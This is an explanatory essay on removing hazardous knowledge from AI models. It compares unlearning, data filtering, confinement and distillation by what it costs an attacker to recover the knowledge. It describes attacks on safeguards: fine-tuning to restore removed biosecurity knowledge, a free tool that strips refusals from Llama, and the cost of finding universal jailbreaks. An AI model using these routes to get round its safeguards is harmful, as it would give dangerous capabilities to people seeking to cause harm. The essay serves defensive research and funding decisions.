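# Attacker recovery cost as the test for funding knowledge removal from AI models

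## What knowledge removal is and what it costs to undo

Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave an AI model without a chosen body of knowledge, such as laboratory techniques for making a virus more dangerous. The model is usually a language model, but the idea applies equally to models that work on biological sequences. Developers can remove knowledge before, during or after training. Attackers may be able to put the knowledge back, so researchers judge a method largely by its recovery cost, which is all that an attacker must spend on computing, data, skill and failed attempts to restore the knowledge to a stated level. A funder considering a grant for this work has to decide how high that cost should be and what to compare it with.

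### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with the input text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The weights start out random. During training, the computer repeatedly takes a passage, measures the error in the model's prediction, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, uses billions or trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, selected body of text, for instance to turn the model into a polite assistant. Most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

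Anyone who holds the weights can run this procedure on any text they like. They need far less text than the developer did because they start from a model that has already learned language and general science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them with about 305 million, less than a thousandth as many.

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch what users do and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month, because copies stay in circulation. Anyone who holds a copy can also switch off any filter that came with it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model.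 A defence can only make this harder, so the argument is about how much work an attacker must do.

### Removing refusals and removing knowledge

Most safety training teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing the knowledge it gained in pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue against relying on such training because attackers can still draw out the model's underlying abilities through fine-tuning or a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal.

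In 2026, Financial Times reporters used a free tool to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, republished in The Irish Times). The altered model then answered questions about toxins that the original had declined. The tool added no knowledge of toxicology, so the answers were already in the weights.

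Knowledge removal is for cases where a model's refusals have already failed. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports a small comparison using two prompts. An automated search for a jailbreak got past the refusals of an ordinary 34-billion-weight chat model in fewer than 50 steps. Against a copy that had gone through unlearning (knowledge removal applied to a model that has already learned the material), the same search still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The simulated attacker could not change the weights in this comparison. In a separate test on a smaller model, fine-tuning brought back the removed cybersecurity knowledge.

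### Four ways to remove knowledge

Suppression after training is the cheapest approach, because it starts from a finished model. Its best-known form is representation misdirection, or RMU, which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts among the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between reading a text and predicting what follows. The developer collects a "forget set" on the hazardous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary text, then fine-tunes the model to make this quantity small:

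$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\|M(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\|^2$$

$M(x)$ stands for the activations of the model being edited at a chosen layer, $M_0(x)$ for those of the original model, and $u$ for a random direction; the developer sets $c$ and $\alpha$. The first term moves the activations for hazardous text $x_f$ towards a single meaningless point, while the second keeps those for ordinary text $x_r$ where they were. Li and colleagues, who introduced the approach, at one stage called it CUT and computed the direction instead of drawing it at random. Circuit breaking has the same two-part design with a different target. It trains small add-on matrices at several layers until the activations for harmful text lie at right angles to their old values, which should scramble the information they carried. These edits can be small. Li and colleagues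 found that updating three layers was enough.

Data filtering removes unwanted material from a model's pretraining text before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues first used a word search to clear every document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, more than 90% of the collection, and then had a small classifier check the rest. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training took. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search caught, about 8% of the pretraining text. Rathi and Radford filter single tokens instead, because hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, they reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less loss of ability in biology. Filtering depends on accurate labels, however. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025)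 point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien's classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

Confinement aims to limit the effects of hazardous text to certain parts of the model, since some of that text will get into training anyway. Shilov and colleagues reserve a few parts of each layer for the target subject. Documents labelled hazardous can change only the reserved weights. During training on documents labelled harmless, the reserved weights are switched off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Hazardous documents that nobody labelled still tend to update the reserved weights, so the method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the target, the method needed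 about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. One training run then yields a full model for trusted users and reduced ones for everybody else.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first suppress the knowledge in the teacher and then train a student with random weights to imitate it. Because the student copies only the teacher's outputs, it mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't show in its outputs. In their tests, the student relearned the removed subject much more slowly than the teacher did. The drawback is having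 to train a second model. Their variant UNDO reduces the computing by starting the student from a copy of the suppressed teacher mixed with random noise. Adding more noise makes the removal more durable but takes more computing. At its strongest setting, on small models and toy subjects, UNDO needed 60–80% of the computing of a full retraining on perfectly filtered data.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, grade the results of unlearning by depth. A method may stop the model from expressing the knowledge, weaken the internal traces of it, or leave a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. They found no method that achieved the third result. Their survey deals mainly with edits to finished models, so this finding does not carry over to filtering training data.

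### The WMDP benchmark

The usual test of whether knowledge removal has worked is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built. In one version of their paper, it has 1,520 questions on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. The questions cover only what leads up to the dangerous material, borders on it or forms a component of it, because a public list of truly hazardous questions would help attackers.

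There is some evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and the two models they tested scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But the withheld questions are also multiple-choice. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge, but a high score does not show that it could combine the facts into a working plan or give an attacker the right help at the right moment. Many of the biology questions also come from open-access papers that were probably in the pretraining text, so a model may be reciting what it memorized.

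Guesswork is the more awkward problem for anyone measuring recovery. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They had trained their own models on data that included the literature, but only until the models scored about 50%. They therefore made two stricter versions. One keeps 868 questions, after dropping those that three other models could guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions, and the model rates each answer separately so that it cannot compare them.

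The 46% figure also makes very low scores look odd. Unlearning lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology part, while its score on a broad test of academic knowledge barely moved (58.5% to 57.0%). A model that lacked the biology knowledge but was otherwise good at exams might be expected to score above 29% just from how the answers look. A score so close to chance may mean that unlearning damaged the way the model handles the subject without removing all of the knowledge. The model's score on introductory virology, which nobody wanted to remove, also fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

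### The parts of recovery cost

For a stated level of recovery $L$, the attacker's bill is a sum:

$$C(L) = C_{\text{computing}} + C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{skill}} + C_{\text{failed attempts}}$$

Computing is the easiest part of an attacker's recovery cost to measure, and it is often a small part. O'Brien's heaviest attack ran for about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

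The cost of data is harder to estimate. The attacker needs text on the missing subject, and published experiments tend to supply it. For example, O'Brien and colleagues attacked with WMDP's own biology forget set, which includes the papers that Li and colleagues drew the benchmark's questions from. A real attacker has no dataset so closely matched to the goal and must find, select and clean one. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is a serious obstacle.

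Skill covers choosing the training settings, noticing when a run has gone wrong and judging whether the recovered answers are true. Attackers can suddenly need little of it if somebody builds it into a tool. The maker of the refusal-stripping tool told the Financial Times that its users had produced more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

Published figures rarely include failed attempts. Lee and colleagues ran several attacks with different settings and reported the strongest, which is the right way to find the worst case. But an attacker does not know in advance which setting will work best, so the attacker also spends compute on the others. If the best run takes 10 GPU-hours and the attacker has to try eight settings with runs of the same length, the total is 80 GPU-hours.

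Only one attacker has to pay to recover the removed knowledge, because that attacker can then post the recovered weights for others to download.

### Why the level matters

In an invented example, a model scores 65% on a four-choice test of a hazardous subject. Two laboratories use different methods to remove the knowledge, and both treated models score 27%. An attacker then fine-tunes both models on text about the subject.

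| Training tokens used by the attacker | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 1 million | 38% | 28% |
| 5 million | 46% | 31% |
| 20 million | 54% | 46% |
| 100 million | 60% | 63% |
| 300 million | 63% | 65% |

If "recovered" means regaining half of the lost points, the threshold is 46%. Model A reaches it after 5 million tokens and Model B after 20 million, so B's treatment looks four times as strong. If it means coming within two points of the original score, the threshold is 63%, which B reaches after 100 million tokens and A after 300 million. The second definition reverses the laboratories' ranking and requires sixty times as much computing for Model A, although neither model has changed. On WMDP's biology part, the 46% threshold would be worse than arbitrary, because always choosing the longest answer also scores 46%.

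Researchers use such curves in two ways. Shilov and colleagues count how many tokens on the removed subject it takes to bring a model's error down to that of an untreated model, and get 13 million after RMU and 92 million after their own method. Roland and colleagues measure how much a model recovers after an attacker trains it on about half a million tokens. They express this as a compute ratio, the share of ordinary training that would have produced the same error. A ratio of 1 means full recovery, but a model never trained on the subject can score well above 0. In their tests on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories on one topic reached 0.65 without any attack, presumably because other stories had taught it most of what it needed. Neither method shows how much recovery would make a model useful to someone planning harm, and no WMDP score is known to mark that level.

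Four standards compete to say when recovery costs enough:

- Under the never-trained standard, a treated model passes if restoring the knowledge costs about as much as teaching it to a model trained in the same way on everything else.
- Under the attacker's-budget standard, it passes if recovery costs more than a specified attacker could spend.
- Under the learning-from-scratch standard, the bar is the cost of training a model from random weights until it has the capability, with no released model to start from.
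- Under the cheapest-alternative standard, recovery has to cost more than the attacker's easiest other route to the same help, such as a textbook or an untreated model.

Opponents argue that funders should put their money elsewhere, because outside testers have repeatedly undone these safeguards within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

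## The never-trained model as the standard

The never-trained standard compares a treated model with the never-trained baseline, a model that went through the same training without the unwanted material. If an attacker can restore the subject in the treated model with less training than the baseline needs to learn it, the difference should come from what is left of the subject in the treated model's weights, since the two models share everything else.

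The main argument for this standard is that it doesn't depend on a list of known attacks. A tester who questions a treated model learns only how it responds to those questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that nobody can try every jailbreak. Models treated with RMU held up well against many automated jailbreaks but failed against ones that people wrote by hand. If a model's weights contain nothing about a subject, no jailbreak can extract information about it, including jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet. The standard is also fair to developers, who only have to match what they would have achieved by leaving the material out of training.

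### The recovery ratio

The recovery ratio puts the comparison into one number. For a stated level of recovery $L$,

$$R(L) = \frac{C_{\text{treated}}(L)}{C_{\text{baseline}}(L)}$$

The ratio divides the cost of bringing the treated model to level $L$ by the cost of teaching the never-trained baseline to the same level. A ratio of 1 meets the standard. A ratio of 0.1 means that the attacker's cost is a tenth of the cost of teaching the subject afresh. The compute ratio of Roland and colleagues instead describes how far a model has recovered after a fixed attack.

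In the earlier example of two invented laboratories, both treated models started at 27%. Suppose someone also trains a baseline on everything except the hazardous subject, and it reaches 46% after 40 million tokens and 63% after 200 million.

| Level of recovery | Tokens, Model A | Tokens, Model B | Tokens, baseline | Ratio, A | Ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 5 million | 20 million | 40 million | 0.125 | 0.5 |
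| 63% | 300 million | 100 million | 200 million | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Model B fails at both levels because the attacker needs only half as much training as the baseline. Model A needs more training than the baseline to reach 63%, but it reached 46% on an eighth of the baseline's tokens, so some knowledge must have survived. Its slower progress after that has some cause other than missing knowledge. A ratio well below 1 at any level is therefore good evidence that knowledge remained, while a ratio of 1 at a single level is much weaker evidence that it was removed.

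The ratio also depends on which costs it includes. Suppose finding and cleaning text on the subject costs $20,000 for either model, and computing costs $500 for the treated model and $4,000 for the baseline. The ratio is 0.125 for computing alone and 20,500 / 24,000, or about 0.85, with the data included. A test for leftover knowledge should count only training, because the shared data cost obscures the difference between the models, but an estimate of what an attacker would pay has to count everything. The experiments in this section all measure training or accuracy, so they are mainly evidence about whether knowledge remained.

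### Earlier measures of relearning

Researchers first measured relearning in image classifiers, which are small enough to train twice. Deeb and Roger trace the practice to work by Golatkar and colleagues in 2020. *Fast-NTK* (2023) measures relearning by the number of epochs, or full passes through the removed examples, that a model needs before its training error on them falls below a fixed value. The paper's "golden baseline" is a model trained only on the data to be kept.

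The Anamnesis Index turned this into a ratio by dividing the treated model's relearning time by that of a model retrained without the removed data. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning and a value far below 1 suggests leftover information. Both times run until the model comes within a set margin of the original accuracy, because waiting for it to reach or pass that accuracy can mislead. The survey describes relearning time alone as easy to understand but weak as a test. The recovery ratio is the Anamnesis Index with the attacker's costs in place of epochs.

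A newer measure avoids having to choose a level at all. Tran and Woo, in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, start from a familiar fact about fine-tuning. Two models can begin with the same accuracy on a task, yet the one that trained on related material will learn it faster. Its weights hold useful knowledge that its scores don't show. They add up the model's remaining error over the whole of the relearning run:

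$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \left[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\Phi(\theta_t)$ is the error on the removed data after $t$ steps of relearning, and $\Phi(\theta^*)$ is the lowest error that training can reach. A model that relearns quickly has a small total. The total would reflect both Model A's early gains and its late slowness, although the two could offset each other.

Tran and Woo aim to make the delay as long as possible, which differs from the never-trained standard. Their method pushes up the error on the removed data and mixes random noise into the weights at every step. It may produce a model that is harder to retrain than one that never saw the data, and their measure would count the extra difficulty as a gain. They also prove an upper limit on the delay, but only for a class of smooth, bowl-shaped error functions that generally excludes those of large neural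 networks.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger object that relearning time is usually reported without a reliable baseline. If a treated language model recovers a subject in 100 steps, nobody can tell whether that is fast without knowing how long a model that never learned the subject would take, and finding out requires pretraining a second model. They therefore designed a test that doesn't need one.

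The test uses facts so unrelated that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest, such as the years of different historical events. After the developer unlearns all of them, the tester fine-tunes the model on four-fifths of the facts and tests it on the remaining fifth. The fine-tuning cannot have taught the model that last fifth, so any of those facts it now gets right were still in its weights after unlearning, and the fine-tuning only made the model more likely to produce them.

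Their strict definition of removal requires that the weights after unlearning contain no information about the right answer. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the date had been 1949 instead, the weights of a model that had truly lost this fact would not differ in any predictable way. In symbols, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ is zero, where $Y$ is the right answer and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning.

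Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the model's error on the unwanted text while lowering it on the rest), and training on wrong answers. The researchers tuned each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep. The unlearning used ordinary prose and the attack used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by disrupting one format. The tester trained the model on 628 questions and examined it on 157.

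They report a recovery rate, which is the treated model's accuracy on the exam questions after this training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. (It involves no costs, so it is not the recovery ratio.) For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when they strengthened RMU until the model scored only 25% on the material it should have kept, retraining still brought back most of the historical dates.

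The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because accuracy includes the 25% that a model gets by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, the recovered model would score about 70%. That is 45 of the 55 points above guessing, or a little over four-fifths. With 157 questions and two runs, each accuracy figure is also uncertain by up to about five and a half points.

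The result was different for facts taught by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and then applied the same unlearning methods. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same attack, so those two methods seem to have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one such set of facts, but a developer who demonstrates unlearning on facts it has just taught the model may be reporting a much better result than it would get on knowledge from pretraining.

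They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model some birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the facts still had to be in the first half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on birthdays the model was meant to keep was 82%. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays soon brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

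Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard to reach, without removing it completely, could be enough for safety. They argue for the stricter test because testers can try only the attacks they know, so they are bad at judging how hard knowledge is to reach and have tended to overestimate how well models resist jailbreaks. Whether the information is still there is a narrower question, and fine-tuning gives some direct evidence on it. They expect removal to give better guarantees, though they accept that later work may find a less demanding target that is safe enough. They also want researchers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or make it harder to access, and to release the treated models so that others can attack them.

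This is a good argument for running the test, but passing it proves less than failing it. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass, because bringing back some facts would not expose the others. The test also covers only facts. Deeb and Roger could not see how to apply it to a skill such as coding, where learning some parts helps with the rest. Planning an attack with a pathogen is partly a skill, so a model could pass on every fact without that skill being tested.

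### Recovery from harmless data

The never-trained baseline is easiest to use where someone can afford to train it. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses image classifiers partly for that reason, and partly because removing a list of particular pictures has a clear right answer, which is a model trained without them. The paper's never-trained standard is that, after the same further training, the treated model should be no more accurate on the removed examples than the retrained one.

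In their main experiment, the classifier was trained on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and they tried to remove the 500 pictures of airplanes that looked least like typical airplanes. The baseline, retrained without those 500, recognised slightly under half of them because it had learned about airplanes from the other 4,500. Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on the 500 pictures to about the same level, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the removal had worked.

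They then continued training each model on the data it was supposed to keep, without any of the removed pictures. Accuracy on the removed pictures rose to nearly 100% after several of the methods, including circuit breaking, while the baseline's accuracy hardly changed. The treated models must therefore have retained information about those pictures, and an attacker could recover it while spending almost nothing on data. An outside attacker might not have the model's own training data, however, and the effect was somewhat weaker when the further training used new pictures instead.

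The result depended on the choice of pictures. When Siddiqui and colleagues removed typical airplanes instead, the retrained baseline recognised nearly all of them before any attack, and the researchers saw no difference between the removal methods and the baseline. The baseline could recognise those pictures from everything else it had learned. The same must be true of some hazardous knowledge. If a capable model can infer a fact from ordinary textbooks, leaving out the documents that state the fact will not remove it, so an attacker does not need to recover it.

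Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the methods that failed had barely changed the weights, while the more resistant ones had moved them far from their original values, so this distance could be used to predict failure. Two methods based on this idea did best. One adds random noise to every weight and then retrains on the data to be kept, and the other explicitly pushes the weights away from their original values. But the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

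### Models with the same outputs and different weights

Lee and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that testing a model's answers is not enough to show that knowledge has been removed. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a baseline on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the baseline's outputs on text in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its answers, the fine-tuned model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But with further training on Korean, it picked up the language much faster than the baseline. A new model trained from random weights to copy the same outputs learned Korean at about the baseline's speed. They found the same pattern when they treated multiplication and division as the unwanted skill and kept addition and subtraction.

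The experiment is the best support for the never-trained standard because the fine-tuned copy and the new model both behaved like the baseline before the attack. Only their weights can explain the difference afterward.

In practice, a developer has no perfect baseline to copy and has to start from a model that has gone through unlearning. Lee and colleagues distilled such models after three different unlearning methods, and in some cases the students' relearning curves came close to the baseline's. A poor teacher weakened the result. In the arithmetic tests, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a teacher trained to spread its predictions evenly on the unwanted material. The RMU teacher's student was also easier to retrain than the other teacher's.

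They score UNDO, their cheaper variant of distillation, on a scale from ordinary unlearning to filtering:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

$P$ is a model's performance on the removed subject after the same attack. For example, if the attack brings the unlearned model to 80%, the filtered model to 30% and the UNDO model to 40%, the score is (40 − 80) / (30 − 80), or 0.8. UNDO reached about 1 at its strongest setting, which took 60–80% as much compute as full retraining. The score compares how much performance an attacker recovers with the same effort, while the recovery ratio compares the effort needed to reach the same performance. A model that matches the filtered model throughout an attack does well on both.

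The result on WMDP was weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and attacked it in seven ways. UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they stopped the distillation too early, because they used an amount of text equal to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, compared with 20–35% in the toy experiments. That is plausible, but testing it would require a longer run. They compared UNDO on Gemma only with other unlearning methods, since a filtered Gemma would have required pretraining the model again. The result therefore cannot show how close UNDO came to the never-trained standard on a hazardous subject.

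### Whether distillation beats filtering

Lee and colleagues argue that filtering a whole pretraining collection is often infeasible because somebody has to label all of it. Their unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the data, and the distillation that followed needed none. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save on running costs, so they could add an unlearning step beforehand. They could also test the suppressed teacher and keep adjusting it before starting distillation, the expensive stage. With filtering, they see the filter's effect only after pretraining has finished.

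The labelling argument is weaker than it looks. A developer with a few labelled documents can use them to train a small classifier that labels the rest, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with little computing. UNDO also saves only a modest amount of computing, since its strongest setting still takes more than half as much as a pretraining run. It can run with less, but in the language test its robustness rose roughly in line with the computing used, so a small run gives little protection.

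The comparison also relied on perfect filtering. A program can separate Korean from English almost without error, but filters for hazardous biology miss relevant documents or discard many harmless ones. A fairer test would compare an imperfect filter with an imperfect teacher on a hazardous subject, but Lee and colleagues did not run one. On present evidence, a developer about to start pretraining has better reason to filter than to distil. The case for distillation is stronger when a model already exists or when the developer plans to distil it anyway.

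### What the ratio leaves out

A model might fail the standard even if it no longer held a single complete fact about the removed subject. A method could delete every fact but leave the structure that had grown up around them, and a little training might then restore the facts quickly. Faster relearning therefore may not always mean that the weights still hold the knowledge, but this matters little for safety. If the remaining structure makes the facts easier to put back, the attacker benefits in the same way as if the facts had stayed.

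Slow relearning is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger warn that relearning time can mislead when a developer uses methods designed to make fine-tuning slow, since these can delay an attacker without removing the knowledge. *UNO* (2025) compared how often treated image generators and a retrained one produced the forgotten kind of image after 50 training updates. Every treated model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities. A result of 1 or above on one subject is therefore weak evidence about another, and it needs to be confirmed with a second kind of attack.

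For a body of knowledge, the baseline depends partly on what the developer chooses to filter out. Siddiqui and colleagues note that it is hard to separate dangerous biology from the general biology a model should keep, or to find every document from which it learned the dangerous part. O'Brien and colleagues' strict word search and their two-stage filter would produce different baselines. Leaving out more data makes the baseline slower to teach, which lowers the ratio for the same treated model. A laboratory could raise its ratio by choosing a narrow filter for the baseline, so a funder would need to settle the filter before seeing any results.

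The larger problem is that a perfect ratio doesn't tell a funder what an attacker has to pay. Rearranging the definition gives

$$C_{\text{treated}}(L) = R(L) \times C_{\text{baseline}}(L)$$

Suppose one model has a ratio of 1 on a subject that costs $400 to teach to the baseline, and another has a ratio of 0.2 on a subject that costs $1 million. The first model passes even though an attacker can recover the knowledge for $400, while the second fails even though recovery costs $200,000.

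Some never-trained models are very easy to teach. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for image classifiers retrained without one class of picture, for ten different classes. Each retrained model scored 0% on its missing class. One attack raised accuracy on that class to between 39% and 86%, with an average of about 70%, while accuracy on the other classes fell by only about a point. Another attack raised it to about 23% on average. Models trained on every class scored between 74% and 98% on the ten classes. A removal method that perfectly matched the retrained model would have let the stronger attack recover most of the missing knowledge. The standard set by the retrained models also depended heavily on the attack used.

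These are small image classifiers, and learning to recognise one more kind of picture is very different from learning virology. For a language model, the ceiling on recovery cost depends on the cost of teaching the subject to a model whose training data excluded it, and how slowly that model learns can depend partly on how its weights are represented. Better removal methods can bring the ratio of recovery cost to this ceiling closer to 1, but the attacker's cost then depends on how quickly a generally capable model learns a new subject and how easily the attacker can find text to teach it.

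## The attacker's budget as the standard

Under the attacker's-budget standard, removing knowledge from an AI model is worth funding if restoring that knowledge would cost more than the likely attacker can spend.

This standard has advantages over comparison with a model never trained on the knowledge. An attacker doesn't care how that baseline would perform, and a funder who wants to prevent harm has little reason to care either. The developer can test a model without pretraining a second one. Removal that leaves some knowledge behind can still pass if that knowledge is expensive enough to recover. The cost of defeating any safeguard can also be measured in dollars, so a funder can compare a grant for unlearning with a grant for better jailbreak defences.

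### The work factor

Computer security has had a version of this standard since 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included the work factor among the design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle, borrowed from physical security, is to compare the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal needs 26 days to try them all, so the password may be good enough against that person. A computer that makes a million guesses a second needs less than half a second.

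They also warned that the principle fits computers only imperfectly. The password calculation works because the attacker can do no better than try every password. Many protections have no such systematic attack, so intruders get past them by waiting for a hardware fault or finding a programming mistake. Nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

If a model never saw the hazardous material, the attacker has to teach it, and testers can estimate the cost by doing the same. Their estimate may be too high if the attacker knows a more efficient way to train, but it is based on a known amount of work. If a method has only suppressed the knowledge, the attacker is looking for a shortcut to something already in the weights. Testers who fail to find that shortcut in a month have learned little about how long an attacker will need. A recovery cost for a model that never saw the material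 is easier to trust than the same figure for an unlearned one, so even a funder who cares only about cost has a reason to ask whether any knowledge remained.

### From effort to risk

A funder can't tell from a dollar cost how much harm a safeguard prevents. For that, developers can use a safety case, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. The developer has a red team try to break the safeguards and uses the results to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. It then uses a numerical model to estimate how much that effort would deter misuse, and therefore how much risk remains. The developer keeps measuring after release so it can respond if evasion becomes easier.

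Suppose 1,000 people a year would like to use a model to cause serious harm. Of these, 600 can spend up to $100, 300 up to $2,000, 90 up to $50,000 and 10 up to $1 million. In one version, the chance of succeeding with the model's help is 0.001% for the poorest group, 0.01% for the next, 0.1% for the third and 1% for the richest. In the other version, everybody has a 0.02% chance.

| Recovery cost | People who can pay | Expected attacks a year if the chance rises with budget | Expected attacks a year if the chance is equal |
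|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,000 | 0.226 | 0.200 |
| $500 | 400 | 0.220 | 0.080 |
| $5,000 | 100 | 0.190 | 0.020 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.002 |

Raising the recovery cost from $50 to $5,000 shuts out 900 of the 1,000 people. That removes 90% of the risk if everyone is equally dangerous, but only about 16% if the people with more money are also more dangerous. How much the safeguard reduces risk therefore depends on a judgement about attackers that no experiment on the model can settle.

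The table also assumes that every attacker pays separately. With open weights, only the first has to pay if they publish the recovered model, so the relevant budget is that of the best-funded person willing to publish one, who may mean no harm. Clymer's hypothetical developer has an advantage because its assistant runs on its own servers, so it can close a gap when somebody finds one.

### A dollar price for jailbreaks

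The most careful public estimate of the cost of breaking a safeguard concerns jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, and they estimate what an attacker would spend to find one.

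Their attacker has a large pool of candidate jailbreaks and tries them in random order. Each candidate first gets a quick test on 8 requests, and the attacker drops it unless at least half succeed. Survivors go on to a test of 103 requests, enough to be statistically confident that the success rate really clears 75%. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left[\,8 + \bar{s}\,(103 - 8)\,\right] \times \frac{n}{\sum_v w_v} \times r$$

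Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt and $\bar{s}$ is the average chance that a candidate survives the quick test. The pool holds $n$ candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests, so the fraction gives the number of candidates the attacker should expect to try. The last factor, $r$, is at least 1 and corrects for near-duplicates. Ten working jailbreaks based on one idea amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find by chance than any of ten separate weaknesses would be.

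Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of the candidates survive the quick test, one in 40 passes both tests, and $r$ is 1.5. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the total cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 40 × 1.5, or about $53. An attacker who skipped the quick test would make 103 attempts on every candidate and spend about $309.

Costs differed greatly between companies. A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in four of the domains, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581. The researchers found none for either model in biology, and none in any domain for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In those cases they report a cost above $14,200. This is a statistical lower bound based on how many candidates they tried without success, and it applies only to an attacker who searches the way they did.

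When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the ranking of the models stayed the same but the dollar amounts changed considerably. An attacker who skipped the quick test would pay up to about ten times as much. They also assume that the attacker has their software, and they say that for anyone else the figures are good only for relative comparison, not as absolute prices. That is a serious limit for this standard, because a budget is an absolute amount. A funder can use a ranking to see which of two safeguards is stronger, but not whether either is strong enough.

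A similar sum works for restoring removed knowledge by fine-tuning:

$$C = C_{\text{data}} + \frac{c_{\text{run}} + c_{\text{check}}}{p}$$

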